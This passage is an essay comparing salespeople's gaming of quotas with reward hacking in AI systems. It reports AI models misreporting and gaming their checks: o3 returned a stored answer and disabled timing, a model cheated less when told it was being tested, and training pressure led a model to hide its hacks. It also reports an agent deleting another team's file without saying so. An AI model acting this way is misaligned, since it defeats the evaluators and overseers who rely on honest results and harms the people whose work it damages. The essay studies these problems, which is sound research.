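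Participants who chose the fixed rate did 8 percent worse than people randomly assigned to it. A firm that offers only a steep plan might therefore deter some less motivated applicants. But the experiment does not show that steep plans save money, because average pay was higher under the rising rate. Larkin and Leider also cite a survey at an enterprise software company, where salespeople expected to earn nearly eight times the commission they earned on average. The respondents had no financial reason to answer accurately, so bravado may explain part of the gap.

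Some economists argue that a quota can be the best plan even when salespeople judge their prospects correctly. Oyer (2000), in *A Theory of Sales Quotas with Limited Liability and Rent Sharing*, showed that under certain assumptions about salespeople's preferences and how sales vary, the firm does best with a lump-sum bonus for meeting a quota. In this model, the salesperson has job-specific skills and cannot be made to pay the firm after poor results, so the firm must motivate with rewards alone. A commission on every dollar pays partly for sales that would have come in anyway, whereas a bonus for reaching a demanding quota goes mainly to people who worked for it. The sales plan designers Benson interviewed made a similar argument. An account manager whose quota consists of contract renewals can get most of the way there with little effort, so it makes sense to concentrate pay on the rest.

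Oyer's model covers only one period, so the salesperson has no later quarter to take sales from. Au and Kawai add a second period and find that a firm can benefit because its salespeople game the quota. In their model, the firm wants to discourage poor work by threatening lower future rewards. But once a salesperson has missed the quota, the firm would rather offer a new, easier bonus to get them working again, and a salesperson who foresees this has less reason to fear the threat. A quota makes the threat more believable because people who just miss it hold their finished sales back for the next period. The firm cannot tell who is holding sales back, and an easier bonus would pay those people for work they have already done, so the firm has a reason to keep the original terms.

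The argument works only if the timing games cost the firm little. In the model, the salesperson delays sales but does not cut prices, so the model probably does not describe a vendor that loses 6 to 8 percent of its revenue to discounts.

### Limiting the games

Salespeople can exploit a pay plan in many ways besides discounting. In *How Salespeople Game the System*, Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025) used interviews in several industries to sort these methods into eight categories. One is sandbagging, or pushing deals back. Others, like falsifying data and inventing customers, are closer to fraud. Gardner and colleagues advise firms to close loopholes in their pay plans, look for suspicious patterns in their data, keep monitoring sales and explain the rules clearly to the sales team.

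A firm could adapt Larkin's method to flag any deal that had an unusually large discount and closed in a quarter when the salesperson's commission on it was far higher than it would have been in the quarter before or after. Someone outside the sales team should probably review those deals, since the salesperson's manager may have needed them just as much.

Monitoring has limits because salespeople supply much of the information. Benson's interviewees said salespeople sometimes misreport a deal's progress in the firm's tracking software to keep managers who would prefer a different closing date from stepping in. Gardner and colleagues accept that firms may tolerate some gaming if it does little harm and stopping it would disrupt sales. But a firm may not know how much harm gaming does unless it compares discounts with commissions on each deal.

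## What the sales cases share with reward hacking in AI systems, and where they differ

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behavior more common. The score works roughly like a commission plan, and it too can reward the wrong behavior.

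*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes a case in which METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system calculated the correct answer, compared it with the program's answer and timed the run. o3's program found the answer that the scoring system had already stored and returned it without doing the calculation. It also turned off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the run seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time.

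How often reward hacking happens depends on the task and the model. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes newer figures for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these rates ran from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

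### Two gamed measures side by side

METR does not discuss salespeople, so the comparison in this table is an inference from its report and Larkin's study.

| | Larkin's software vendor | METR's speed test |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wanted | Profitable sales | A fast program that does the calculation |
| What the designer measured | Revenue recorded in the quarter | Whether the answer matched, and the time taken |
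| Where the reward jumps or steepens | At each rise in the commission rate | At a matching answer, with faster times counting for more |
| What the agent knew | The commission schedule and its own sales so far | Where to find the stored answer, and that using it was not what the user wanted |
| Who bore the cost | The vendor, through discounts and extra commission | METR, which had to find the false result and exclude it |

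In both cases, the measure was reasonable until someone had a way to change it without doing the work. But o3 went further than a salesperson who shifts the date of a sale, and what it did was closer to inventing a customer. A customer who signs in March instead of April still gets working software, whereas o3's program was useless to anyone who needed the calculation.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post that its author calls very tentative, describes a closer match to a timing game. The author gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a known flaw in its scoring, and raised the target score beyond the model's easy reach. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the scorer metered. That work was real but did not count against the model, much as a salesperson moves a real order into the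 quarter where it pays best.

The cases can also differ in who is harmed. A vendor with a bad commission plan loses its own money, but when an AI developer chooses a bad reward, other people may suffer. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

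### Pass-or-fail tests and smoother rewards

Pass-or-fail scoring resembles a quota because a result just below the threshold earns nothing. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes all 20 tests and 0 otherwise. A model whose program passes 19 can raise the score from 0 to 1 by adding code that recognizes the last test and returns the expected answer. If each test earned a twentieth of a point, the same trick would add only 0.05.

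The jump in reward can also distort what a model learns. If a model makes 100 attempts at a task that is too hard for it, and the only two that score do so by cheating, training reinforces only the cheating. Partial credit would also reinforce honest attempts that came close, though the cheating attempts would still score higher.

A salesperson who has no hope of reaching quota can save orders for the next quarter, but a model usually cannot save passed tests for another task. The size of the shortfall also matters less to a model that can tamper with the scoring. A salesperson $400,000 short of quota would need many customers willing to sign early, whereas a program that makes the scorer report success can turn a complete failure into full marks. Benson found salespeople's results bunched just above quota, but looking for similar bunching would therefore be a poor test for this kind of reward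 hacking.

Models also exploit rewards that have no jump or kink. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes an OpenAI model that scored other models' outputs and gave higher marks to those that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained further models on their outputs, several of which became fixated on creatures.

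METR's results also count against treating jumps as the main cause. Reward hacking by o3 was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a broader set in which many tasks are pass-or-fail. But on RE-Bench, o3 could also read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass, and METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder.

Nonlinear rewards are one of several causes of gaming, both in sales and in AI systems. Even a flat commission can reward discounts that the firm would not want. Similarly, partial credit on a coding test would still reward a model for writing programs that pass the tests and do nothing else well.

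### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. Some members of the Sales Club that Larkin studied had probably just had a lucky year.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extreme values.
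- **Causal:** the person using the measure takes an action that breaks its link with the goal. Building many windmills where the wind is strong, for example, may slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different goals breaks the link.

Timing games fit the adversarial type, and in particular what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In this version, a regulator offers an incentive that adds the measure to what the agent already wants:

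agent's new goal = agent's original goal + regulator's measure

The agent then finds and changes another factor that affects the measure, one the regulator had overlooked or assumed would stay constant. For a quota, this is the closing date. A quarter's sales are some evidence of demand and of how hard the salesperson worked, as long as customers choose the dates to suit themselves. That evidence weakens once salespeople start timing deals to raise their own pay.

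The o3 case has the same form, since o3 changed the measured time without making the calculation faster. But the agent's original goal is harder to identify. A salesperson wants money and free time before seeing any commission plan, and the plan gives them a reason to sell. Training also shapes what the model tends to do, so it does more than add an incentive to a finished agent.

### Contracts with gaps

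Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI rewards with employment and business contracts, though their examples are teachers and mechanics, not salespeople. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. People rarely write one because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers face similar limits, so flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even when the work is careful.

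A firm would like to pay only for sales that would not have happened without the salesperson. It cannot verify which sales those are, because nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have done, so it uses quotas instead. An AI developer who wants code that does what the user needs has a similar problem, and may settle for code that passes a set of tests.

Economists sometimes advise weakening the incentive in such cases. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of self-driving cars may likewise need to reward speed less than they could, because cooperation with other drivers is much harder to measure.

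A more radical remedy is to sell the firm to the agent, who pays a lump sum and keeps everything the business earns. A salesperson who owned a territory this way would bear the full cost of every discount and would gain little from closing a deal in March instead of April. The AI equivalent is to give a system the full set of human values as its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that this is the problem designers are already trying to solve.

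They also say the parallel fails in part because employees have their own interests and need a reason to serve their employer's, whereas an AI system's designer sets its goal. In principle, the designer's and the system's goals therefore match, but they conflict when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. People also bargain over contracts and may hide information while doing so, but designers do not usually negotiate rewards with machines.

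The difference Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress most is that human contracts rely on courts, reputations and social norms to fill their gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reference or guilt. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. They doubt that outside penalties would transfer easily to AI, but they think designers could build something like guilt by making a system predict which actions people would condemn and count those actions as losses.

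Timing games suggest that learning to predict social disapproval would not be enough to stop an AI system from gaming its reward. The salespeople Larkin studied had contracts, managers and reputations, and still gave away revenue to time their deals. Norms probably do more to prevent fraud than to prevent end-of-quarter discounts, which managers approve and customers expect. A system that had learned to predict disapproval might refuse to invent a customer but still cut the price to close a deal before the quarter ended.

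### Reading a contract and learning from a reward

Salespeople can read their contract, work out what each deal will earn them and respond to a new pay plan as soon as it takes effect. o3 cheated on the evaluation even though, as METR points out, it received no reward for its scores. Most likely, similar behavior had earned rewards in training and carried over. A salesperson who moves to a firm with a flat commission no longer has a reason to time deals, but a model may keep taking shortcuts when nothing depends on its score.

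This may help explain why instructions did so little to prevent cheating. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and MIRI reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, it planned to cheat in 95 percent. With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem.

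People taking METR's tests could earn more money by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way that models did. METR adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions used them. Customers' buying schedules also restrain salespeople, as Steenburgh stressed, whereas o3 did not need anyone's consent to use the stored answer.

Salespeople who dislike a plan can also quit, which limits how badly a firm can design it. Because a model cannot quit, its developer may not get this warning of a bad design and has to look for problems in the model's behavior.

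Supervision may be starting to affect models much as it affects employees. In one test environment, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. If this holds more widely, tests may understate how often models cheat elsewhere, just as an audit may understate how often a sales team breaks the rules.

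### When a penalty hides the behavior

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often shows when they are taking a shortcut. Developers might be tempted to penalize reasoning that reveals a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training that puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

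The model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

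A firm would get a similar result if it cut the commission on any deal whose notes said the customer had agreed to sign early. Salespeople would soon stop writing such notes, and many would keep getting customers to sign early. They would be hiding it on purpose, but a model might not be. Training can make a model mention shortcuts less often simply because the attempts that mention them score worse.

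METR warned of this danger in 2025 and suggested that when a monitor catches a model exploiting the scoring function, developers should fix the function instead of punishing the model. For the speed test, this would mean keeping the stored answer where the program cannot reach it. Jensen's advice to take the kinks out of pay plans follows the same reasoning. Both remedies reduce what the agent gains from gaming without giving it a new reason to hide what it does. But a developer can only fix the flaws it finds, and those flaws are harder to find when a model no longer mentions its shortcuts.
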